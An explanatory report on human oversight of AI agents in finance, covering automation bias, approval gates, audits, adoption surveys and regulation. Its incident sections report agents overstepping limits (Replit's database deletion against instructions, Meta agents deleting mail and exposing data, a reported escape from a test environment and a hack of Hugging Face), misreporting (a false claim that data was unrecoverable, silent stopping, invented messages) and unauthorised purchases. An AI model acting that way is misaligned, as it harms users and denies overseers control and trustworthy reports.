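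Professionals did better in a 2026 study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, in which pathologists and other medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix their own mistake. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

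The 7% isn't directly comparable to the 73.2% from the puzzles. The 560 assessments include ones where the AI was right, so the experts' rate of accepting wrong advice must have been higher than 7%. The AI advising the experts also wasn't a language model writing a persuasive paragraph.

Training seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave members of the US public and cadets at the US military academy at West Point an identification task with a guide to match against. The public switched from their own answer to a wrong AI suggestion in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. The study covers only errors of commission, not how often either group would have missed a problem that the AI had not mentioned.

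*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar divide in earlier research. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. A lender should therefore not assume that its analysts would accept three quarters of an agent's mistakes.

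Whether people form a view before seeing the AI's may also explain part of the gap. The medical experts and the cadets did so, but a reviewer who opens a finished note about the furniture maker reads "cover of 1.30" before she has thought about the accounts. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide first. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI-written plans and drafts, and found that most of the differences in overreliance between them were not statistically significant. Asking owners to "think carefully first" is easy, but the lender would have to test whether it works.

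The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If an owner can approve a note with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the lender is making it easier to approve a wrong note than to reject it. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent paragraph about the furniture maker's comfortable cover is therefore less useful to the owner than the page with the cash flow figure, its date, and the date the lender expected.

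### Approving an agent's requests all day

Most of these experiments involved separate judgments, but the owners will see a stream of similar notes. The best data on such streams come from programming, where agents often ask permission before running a command.

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how well people check requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

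An automated check made by Anthropic blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing permission requests with its own check, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. Both are reasons to suspect that 13.6% is too low for a professional at work. However, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than figures from last quarter's accounts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

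Its figures from real use are less clear. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A language model graded the harm, and people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

About 62% of users have also at some point bypassed approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them seem to have become humans on the loop. That works for a programmer who sees the agent's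 output as it appears, but it would work badly for an owner who reads the furniture maker's note the next morning.

People are much more critical of plans, and Claude Code users reject 39% of those they see. Some rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake by the agent. Still, a lender's reviewer might pay more attention to one list of the month's unusual cases than to 400 notes she has to approve in a row.

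Heavier workloads can weaken reviews even when nobody removes them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

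| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, because good code may not need any. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses many defects and that one company with generous AI budgets is not typical.

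*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that AI-written changes typically got human review less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who submits AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it.

The workload result probably carries over to finance better than the quality result. Owners would face the same pressure if the lender used its agent to add borrowers, or to rate monthly those it used to rate quarterly. The quality result is harder to apply because programmers can run tests, and users complain when software breaks. The lender has no such warning when the furniture maker wrongly stays green, so it could cut back on its reviews for a long time without noticing the damage.

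### Reviewing 400 notes a month

Reviewing 400 notes at three minutes each takes 20 hours a month. If we assume reviewers catch 60% of the 23 errors in the lender's earlier estimate, they correct about 14 and let about nine through. If they catch 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured, they correct three and let 20 through.

Reviewing only the scores that change colour is much quicker. In the earlier example, the agent sent 37 warnings in a month, 19 of them false alarms, and missed two borrowers who had deteriorated. Suppose every month is like that one, each review takes three minutes, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see.

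| Notes reviewed | Hours a month | False alarms caught a month | Missed borrowers caught a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 20 | 11 | 14 of 24 |
| The 37 warnings | 1.9 | 11 | None |
| The 37 warnings and 50 others at random | 4.4 | 11 | 2 of 24 |

Checking only the warnings saves 18 hours and catches just as many false alarms. But even careful reviewers will then miss every borrower whose rating wrongly stays green, including the furniture maker.

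The random sample finds few of these borrowers, but it has an 87% chance of finding at least one in a year. The lender would then know that the agent leaves some deteriorating borrowers green and could look for the cause. Checking borrowers just above the 1.25 threshold would find more of them per hour, but only if the errors are small. If the agent used the accounts of the furniture maker's parent, which has five times the cash flow, it would calculate cover of 6.00 and the borrower would look like one of the safest in the book. The lender needs some random checks to find such large errors.

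Whether to review everything depends on how well people stay attentive. A full review takes about 188 more hours a year than the warnings and the sample, and catches about 12 more missed borrowers, or one for every 15 hours. The furniture maker owes 3.6 million, so it is worth spending 15 hours of an analyst's time to learn that it has broken its loan terms.

But that assumes people reading 400 notes catch as large a share of errors as people reading 87. If their detection rate drops to 13.6%, a full review would catch three missed borrowers a year and fewer than three false alarms a month. The shorter review, with a detection rate still at 60%, would catch two missed borrowers a year and 11 false alarms a month in less than a quarter of the time.

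The lender could also spend longer on each sampled borrower. In ten minutes, a reviewer could open the accounts, work out the cover and enter a colour before seeing the agent's. Fifty of these checks would take a little over eight hours and bring the monthly total to about ten.

### What oversight costs

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that banks should reserve human approval for riskier actions. Its author, Wei You Pan, works for MongoDB, a database company that sells to businesses building AI systems. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's AI customer service agent.

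The original, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, gives that range as a share of the costs that rise with use. Language model charges make up another 20% to 25%. The estimate excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, and McKinsey doesn't explain how it arrived at the figures.

Oversight might be three quarters of what the lender spends on each run, but the work would still cost far less than before. If an analyst needs half an hour to rate a borrower by hand, 400 borrowers take 200 hours a month. With the agent, a full review takes 20 hours. In McKinsey's illustration, the cost of opening a bank account falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams overseeing the agents. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of runs. For the scorecard, that would be 40 to 80 borrowers a month, close to the 87 in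 the shorter review.

Pan would decide which actions need approval based on their effect on customers, the value at risk, how easily the bank can reverse them, and how uncertain the case is. He argues that a suspected fraud or a rejected loan may need human approval, while an agent's update to an internal workflow within tight permissions may not. The Financial Stability Board draft likewise ties oversight to the risk and autonomy of each use. This approach gives reviewers fewer cases and more time for each, which is consistent with the evidence on workload.

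The scorecard agent shows that risky cases can be hard to pick out. It updates an internal workflow within tight permissions, yet one wrong colour can affect a borrower's credit and the lender's provisions. The rule that picks out risky cases may also depend on the agent's own output. If the agent mistakenly reads last quarter's accounts and calculates cover of 1.30, that error will lead a rule based on cover to classify the furniture maker as low risk. Broad approval avoids this problem because someone reviews every borrower, whatever the agent has calculated.

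Accountability is another reason for broad approval. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same argument in software firms. Some developers see human review as the bottleneck that prevents AI from delivering its promised gains, while others want people involved and accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review code.

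A signature means little if the person had no time to check the note. Approving every note makes most sense in the first few months, when the lender doesn't yet know the agent's error rate. After that, its analysts' time is probably better spent reviewing the warnings, the borderline cases and a random sample, as long as the lender measures what those reviews catch.

### Measuring an approval gate

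The most direct way for a lender to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant errors and see whether the reviewers stop them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used this method to test whether AI tools help researchers find errors in an AI-written paper. A language model made 36 changes to the paper, each rated easy, medium or hard to find. Every participant got the same version, so differences between groups couldn't come from one group having easier errors.

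The lender could plant notes based on old accounts, on cash flow before tax or on the parent company's figures. Some should leave the borrower green, to test how reviewers handle unchanged scores as well as colour changes. The software has to withdraw each planted note after the reviewer decides, so that a missed one never reaches the live scorecard.

Small tests give only rough estimates of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 36% to 81%. Planting five errors a month gives 60 in a year, and catching 36 of those would narrow the interval to roughly 47% to 72%.

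*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real mistakes reviewers catch. Invented mistakes may be more obvious than real ones. Planting many errors also makes mistakes more common, and people are better at finding things they see often. The lender should therefore copy its planted errors from mistakes the agent has actually made, and plant only a few.

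Reviewers also need to know how often the agent is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with language models as the reviewers. When the models were given the true error rate of 30%, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when they were given the true rate. Under the study's assumptions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to 135 minutes of later damage. People may react differently, but the lender risks little by giving owners the error rate from its own audits instead of a vendor's accuracy claim.

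The change rate, the share of notes that reviewers edit or reject, is easy to collect but hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 1% could mean a very good agent or an inattentive reviewer, so the lender also needs an error rate from a separate audit. If audits point to 23 errors in 400 notes and reviewers change only four notes, the reviewers are missing at least 19 errors. The lender should also check whether the changes were right, since a hurried owner can replace a correct amber rating with a wrong green one.

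Review times can reveal approvals given without checking. An owner who approves 40 notes in four minutes averages six seconds on each and can't have opened the accounts. A slow review is much weaker evidence that the owner did check, because she may have left the note open while doing something else. A log of whether she opened the source link is better evidence, though it can't show that she compared the dates.

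These measures also help the lender decide when it can stop reviewing a type of case. *Counting the Bandages* suggests first auditing about 3/q cases without finding an error, where q is the highest error rate the lender would accept without review. If the lender would accept one wrong score in 200 among borrowers who stay green, q is 0.5% and it needs about 600 clean audits, which takes a year at 50 a month. The lender should restart the count when it changes the model or its tools. The 600 audits support the 0.5% limit only if the auditors catch every error. If they catch 60%, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.8%.

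## Surveys, company accounts and incident reports from agents in use

Reports from firms that already run agents are closer to the lender's situation than controlled tests are, but the firms write most of these reports themselves and choose what to include.

### What surveys count as adoption

According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms are actively adopting agentic AI. This includes the 29% that were piloting agents and the 23% that had reached one of two later stages, called scaling and transforming. The University of Cambridge centre surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, along with AI vendors and regulators.

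A bank testing an agent on ten borrowers in a copy of its database therefore counts the same in the 52% figure as a bank whose agent rates every borrower. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), a summary from the centre's own university, describes the same 52% as "already experimenting", which is the better description for more than half of them.

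The result also depends on who answered. Of the 352 firms, 203 were fintechs (finance companies built around new technology), and 37% of all the firms had fewer than 50 employees. Active adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions, so 45% is the better guide to banks and insurers. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated their own progress, and the centre warns that those most engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond.

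Agent use also appears to be linked to higher profits. Among firms that said AI had made them more profitable, 39% had agents beyond the pilot stage, compared with 18% of those that saw no change. Agents may have raised profits, or successful firms may have had more money to spend on agents. The centre adds that many respondents had probably championed the AI projects and had reasons to report good results. Since 55% of the firms also found it hard to measure the value of AI, the answers about profit are weak evidence.

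*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used some form of AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* gives the sample as 118 firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of the AI uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

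Those figures are weak evidence about agents because only 17% of the uses in 2024 ran on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as the language models inside agents. Most of the rest were probably older systems, such as models that check card payments for fraud.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is the next survey in the series. Legal 500's legal briefing *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that most of these agents only recommend actions, and people decide on them and carry them out. Only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy, which would be two firms if that percentage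 is also based on the full questionnaire.

The 2% figures for full autonomy, from surveys two years apart, are not directly comparable because the earlier survey counted uses of AI and the later one counted firms. A firm with 50 uses, one of them fully autonomous, would have counted as one autonomous use out of 50 in the first survey and as one autonomous firm in the second. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions also changed.

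Other surveys give different figures. The Cambridge centre cites a survey by the chip maker NVIDIA in which 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agentic AI. CIO Dive reports that the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found agents at 62% of financial firms.

| Survey | Share of firms | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2026 | 80% | Agents deployed, mostly to recommend actions |
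| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | 62% | Agents deployed |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 52% | Pilots and anything beyond |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | 42% | Agents in use or under assessment |
| Cambridge again, without pilots | 23% | Scaling or transforming |
| NVIDIA again, production only | 21% | Agents in production |

The Cambridge and NVIDIA results are close when pilots and assessments are excluded. The higher UK share may reflect later answers, larger firms or a looser definition of an agent. Definitions probably also explain the even bigger gap with the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 93% of firms with agents gave them autonomy. An agent that sends a reminder without asking has some autonomy, but few people would call that autonomy broad.

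None of these percentages shows what the agents can change. If the invented lender answered the UK survey, it would report that it has deployed an agent. It would also say that the agent doesn't trade, make payments or approve outcomes for customers, which fewer than 10% of respondents expect their agents to do even after planned deployments. It might reasonably describe the agent as decision support, since a person still decides on every loan. These answers would all be honest, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the agent sets 400 official ratings a month.

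Percentages of firms also don't show how unevenly AI is spread, because a small insurer with one agent that sorts email counts as much in the 80% as a bank with hundreds of agents. The ten largest users in the UK survey accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms considered most important.

For a lender buying an agent, survey answers about suppliers may be more useful than the adoption rate. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Financial Times, says outside companies supply 53% of the most important systems. Only 24% of the firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A faulty update from a shared supplier could cause the same error at several firms at once. If the lender's agent suddenly misread 100 sets of accounts, comparing notes with other lenders that use the same supplier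 could be the quickest way to find the cause.

### Results that companies report

Well-known firms often describe what they forbid more clearly than what their agents do. According to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. Neither this limit nor a ban on financial transactions covers internal scores.

techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), from a trade association, collects live uses of AI in UK finance, covering fraud, insurance, payments and customer service. Its members submitted them, and those members include companies that sell the technology. The Financial Stability Board's case studies come from financial institutions and give more figures, but they leave out the institutions' names, so outsiders can't check the results. The Board chose them to illustrate good practice, which makes failed projects unlikely to appear.

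Only one of the cases below, the fraud system, is an agent by the Financial Stability Board's description. The others are useful because they involve similar work and have similar gaps in evidence.

| System | Reported result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud-rule agent | Fraud losses down over 20% in a year | Losses at similar banks without the agent; honest payments blocked; proposals that staff rejected |
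| Credit-note assistant | Over 80% accuracy in extracting figures; a draft in 15 minutes | Accuracy of analysts on the same documents; time spent checking |
| Loan alerts | Over 95% of bad loans flagged three months ahead | False alarms; similar borrowers who got no help |
| Insurance quotes | A draft in about 45 seconds | Errors; time spent on review |
| Research tool for client managers | Preparation time halved; three times as much contact with clients | Whether clients were better off |

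Most of these accounts compare results from before and after the new system was introduced. None has a comparison group of similar cases handled without the system over the same period, so it is hard to tell what the system achieved from what would have happened anyway.

The bank with the fraud agent compares the first half of its 2026 financial year with the same months of the year before. Suppose its losses fell from 100 million to 80 million. If fraud at similar banks fell by 15% over that time, this bank could have expected losses of 85 million anyway, so everything it did differently, including using the agent, saved 5 million. If fraud at similar banks rose by 10%, it could have expected losses of 110 million, and the saving would be 30 million. The reported 20% fall could therefore overstate or understate the agent's effect.

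The bank could measure the effect directly by switching off the agent's new rules for a random tenth of its cards and recording which payments the rules would have blocked. Comparing fraud in the two groups would show how much the rules prevent. The bank could also check how many of the recorded payments were honest, since the case study doesn't report how many honest payments the rules block. Some customers in the smaller group would suffer fraud that the rules might have stopped, so the bank would want to keep the test short.

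The agent helped to develop or update three quarters of the card fraud rules, but this figure is also hard to interpret because changing one threshold may count as much as inventing a rule. It would be more useful to know what share of the agent's proposals the fraud team rejects, and to have a separate audit of the rules the team accepts.

Even so, this is the most useful of the cases for the lender because of what the bank's staff approve. The bank processes millions of payments a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. Staff instead approve each rule once, and ordinary software applies it to every payment, so a single approval covers far more decisions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight* points out, however, that even approving every rule has limits as firms use more agents.

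The lender could do something similar with accounts. If 100 borrowers use the same accounting package, the agent could propose which line in the package's reports contains operating cash flow. An analyst would check the proposal against several sets of accounts, and code would then read that line for all 100 borrowers. A mistake in the approved rule would affect all 100, so the analyst should spend much longer on it than on a single score. She would also need to recheck it whenever the package changed.

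The two figures reported for the loan alerts are impressive but can leave the main question unanswered. Suppose both are exact and cover the same hypothetical book of 10,000 loans, of which 300 went bad. The models would then have flagged 95% of the bad loans, or 285, and 80% of all flagged borrowers would have avoided default. If those 285 are the 20% of flagged borrowers who defaulted, the models flagged 1,425 borrowers in total, and 1,140 of them did not default.

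By talking to them early, the bank may have rescued all 1,140 businesses, or none if they were all healthy and the models flagged them by mistake. The reported results would be the same in either case. If all the flags were mistakes, about 12% of the sound loans had a false alarm. The number rescued is probably somewhere in between, but the case study doesn't give enough information to work it out.

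To test whether early contact reduces defaults, a bank could contact a random half of the flagged borrowers immediately and the other half a month later, then compare their default rates. The invented lender could also compare borrowers just below the 1.25 threshold, who get a call, with those just above it, who are in nearly the same condition but don't get one. With 400 borrowers, perhaps only 20 would be close enough to the threshold in any month, so this comparison would take years to give a clear answer.

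The credit-note case lacks a human baseline. The assistant's accuracy was just above 80%, but readers can't judge how poor that is without knowing how often analysts copied the wrong figure when they did the work by hand. The bank reports that the assistant matched manual review at finding inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. If there were 20, a perfect result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

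The 15 minutes for a credit proposal and the 45 seconds for an insurance quote cover only the draft. If an underwriter needs ten minutes to review each of the insurer's 4,000 monthly requests, the reviews take about 670 hours a month. That may still be a large saving on a process that used to take one to three business days, but the time customers wait is different from the time staff work. The insurer also reports that it eliminated about 400,000 instances of manual processing in 2025 and used an AI tool to write six million lines of code. Both figures measure the amount of activity and don't show how many mistakes were made.

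The lender can still collect a baseline before its agent goes live. It could have analysts rate 100 borrowers by hand while the agent rates the same borrowers that month without updating any records, then ask a third person to settle the differences. This comparison gets much harder once the analysts stop rating borrowers themselves.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Few public reports describe an agent damaging records inside a bank or insurer. The best-documented financial example of automation that kept running while warnings went unread is the failure at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, which did not involve AI. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in a 2013 order.

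Knight had written new code for the system that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on that function. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started buying and selling, and it could no longer detect when an order was complete. The system made over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

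Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

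Knight lacked several controls. Nobody checked the technician's work, and a second person comparing the eight servers could have prevented the failure. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. It also had no tested way to shut the system down. The emails went to a group, so no single person was responsible for reading them and acting.

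The scorecard agent sends 400 messages a month, most of which report no change. If a warning about failed date checks arrives in the same format and mailbox, the owners may overlook it, as Knight's staff did with their emails. Such a warning should go to one named person, and the software should stop the run until that person responds. The lender's rule holds all writes when 90 scores change instead of the usual 12. Knight had set a limit of this kind but had not connected it.

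### Agents that damaged live data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent replied that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test and live databases.

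Because that separation was missing, the agent's access allowed it to delete everything despite Lemkin's instruction. The false statement about recovery could have done further harm if he had believed it and started rebuilding the records by hand. People should therefore check the backup themselves after an agent has damaged something.

404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* describes a case from 2026. An agent started deleting the inbox of the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, against her wishes, and she had to rush to stop it. She called it a "rookie mistake". Her job is to keep AI systems in line with what people want, so expertise evidently doesn't replace an access rule. If the agent's mail tool had been able to archive messages but not delete them, it could still have cleared her inbox, but she could have recovered the messages.

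Jyoti Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that another agent at Meta took an action without approval, exposing sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident. An approval gate in the software would have stopped the action. Access checks on the data itself would also have limited the damage, because they would have kept those employees out whatever the agent did.

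CNA reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### An assistant that stopped watching

The incident closest to the lender's silent failures involved a consumer product, Meta's assistant Muse, which can send emails, book travel and make purchases. On 8 September 2026, the day Meta launched Muse, Katie Paul of Reuters reported on internal posts by employees who had tested it. One employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and sometimes switched off the monitoring for no apparent reason.

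Users of a monitoring agent expect to hear nothing most of the time, so an agent that has stopped looks the same as one with nothing to report. If the lender's agent was watching for late accounts and stopped on the third of the month, the owners would assume that no accounts had arrived.

The missing control was a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. Separate software raises an alarm when the signal stops. An agent that has stopped refreshing a page could still report every hour that all is well, so its signal should include evidence of its work, such as the time it last opened the accounts folder, taken from the folder's own log.

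Muse also sent messages that nobody needed. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a later Reuters investigation of more than two dozen internal posts. One employee who used Muse for news about tides and fishing weather also received the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances were someone else's. Meta said many of the messages that looked like mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, made up by the model.

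A member of Meta's AI team gave a likely reason, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). Muse's instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions, and it seemed to invent things to write about, often on uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. The lender's agent also has to message every owner every month, so it too may invent news when there is none. The remedy is to have code decide whether to send a message and fill in the old score, the new score and the cover from the scorecard.

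One employee reported that Muse had signed him up for dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, and another reported that it had booked a non-refundable stay without permission. Meta had built in a second agent that monitors Muse's planned actions and, in certain cases, makes it ask for authorisation. It is unclear from the reports whether these purchases fell outside those cases or whether the second agent missed them. A payment tool that blocked any purchase without the user's confirmation would have stopped both.

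The dispute over private messages is about whether users gave Muse permission to read them. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she couldn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse could by default read notifications on Android phones, which can contain the text of messages. Meta says Muse accesses other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant.

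Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse read the messages on an Android phone and an Apple computer, but an iPhone blocked it. On the computer, Muse combined two permissions meant for people with disabilities, one for controlling apps and one for capturing the screen. Least privilege was missing on both the Android phone and the computer. An agent on an analyst's laptop with access to her notifications could see messages about every borrower she handles, even if the loan database lets the agent see only one borrower.

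### What gets reported and what doesn't

Public incidents are a poor guide to how often agents fail. The people affected quickly noticed the deleted database, the inbox and the insurance bill. But nobody at the lender would notice that the furniture maker had wrongly stayed green, so there would be no incident to report. Unnoticed errors in internal records could be far more common than deletions and still rarely make the news.

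Firms also have good reasons to keep quiet about the errors they find. A bank that admits its agent misrated borrowers may worry its investors, invite questions from its supervisor and face complaints from the borrowers. If it corrects the scores before anyone outside notices, it gains little by disclosing the error. The scarcity of public cases from finance is therefore weak evidence that agents there are safe. It could also partly reflect caution, since most agents in the UK survey only recommend actions.

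Some reporting makes the problem look larger than it is. Many of the posts about Muse came from a group where employees go to report faults, so few of them would describe it working well. One tester did write that it was so useful on a three-week honeymoon that it became "the third participant". The two dozen complaints are also hard to compare with the more than 10 million downloads, because they came from staff, who Meta says use different versions from the public. And if Muse invented many of the apparent leaks, its problem was more often reliability than privacy.

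News coverage can also make one event look like several. Infobae and The Straits Times relay the same Reuters investigation, so a count of articles about agent failures would include it at least twice.

Internal counts are more informative, but companies seldom share them. Paul reports that major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40% in a year because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents, while the time staff spent on them rose 70%. The average incident therefore took about a fifth more staff time. The figures don't give a failure rate, because Meta may have written much more software and run many more agents than the year before.

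Better data may come from the UK. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and to near misses, which are errors that a control caught before they did harm. Near misses are useful because they are more common than harmful failures and reveal the same weaknesses. But the number of reports will probably rise at first simply because firms have started to count these incidents.

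The lender can collect its own data without waiting for others to publish. Its agent sets 4,800 scores a year, and the software can log every blocked write, "not scored" result, score that a person later reversed and message that went to the wrong owner. If the log showed 60 blocked writes and six reversed scores in a year, the checks would have stopped ten errors for each one that staff found later. If blocked writes drop to zero the following year, the agent may have improved, or somebody may have switched off a check. The lender can find out which by submitting accounts with the wrong date and seeing whether the software refuses them.

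## What financial regulators and standard setters ask for

A supervisor or auditor may ask to see the lender's log of blocked writes and reversed scores. Whether the lender had to keep one depends on where it operates and how binding the rules are there. Breaking a binding law carries penalties. Supervisory guidance describes how a regulator expects firms to behave. A firm that ignores it usually commits no offence, but may get a worse risk assessment and harder questions from its supervisor. Firms can adopt, adapt or ignore voluntary practices.

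| Text | Force | Does it apply to a scorecard of business borrowers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Law | Yes, at EU banks |
| EU AI Act, credit-scoring duties | Law, from 2 December 2027 | Only to borrowers who are individuals, such as sole traders |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Law | When a score contributes to a refusal of credit |
| US rules on financial-reporting controls | Law | Mainly at listed companies, if scores affect the published accounts |
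| Singapore's AI guidelines | Supervisory guidance, from October 2027 | Yes, at financial institutions in Singapore |
| European Banking Authority's lending guidelines | Supervisory guidance | Yes, at EU banks |
| US model risk guidance | Supervisory guidance | Depends on its scope and on what counts as a model |
| FINRA's 2026 report | A supervisor's observations | No, unless the firm is a US brokerage |
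| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Voluntary | Wherever a firm adopts them |

Much of the law that affects an internal scorecard isn't specific to AI. DORA, for example, covers banks' computer systems in general, and requires banks to limit access to what approved activities need and to record, test and approve system changes. EU banks are therefore legally required to apply least privilege to the scorecard agent.

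### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cannot impose rules on banks. In its June draft, it offered 12 sound practices to choose from and warned that following them would not excuse a firm from local law. The final version of 15 October 2026 is also voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists four practices on running the whole organisation and eight on managing AI throughout its life, from the first risk assessment to handling outside suppliers.

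Under the four organisational practices, the invented lender's board would decide how much risk to accept from AI, name the people responsible, add AI to the firm's existing risk management and revise these arrangements as the technology changes. The other eight practices concern the agent itself. The lender would assess the scorecard's importance and risk before the agent goes live and again while it runs. It would choose a suitable model, check the data, test the agent regularly and plan for outages at its AI supplier. It would also need to understand how the agent produces a score, or add other controls where it can't.

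Smaller firms can apply fewer of the practices, and so can firms that use AI for less important tasks. But if provisions and credit decisions depend on the scorecard's colours, it is a major use of AI even at a lender with 30 employees.

The final version changed the advice on agents more than the overall structure.

| Subject | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Needed for high-risk actions, such as payments above a set value | Needed when an agent meets clear, risk-based triggers set by the firm |
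| Strength of oversight | Depends on importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | Depends on the same factors, and higher-risk uses need more intensive oversight |
| Agents and staff | Firms could adapt personnel controls to agents | Firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans |

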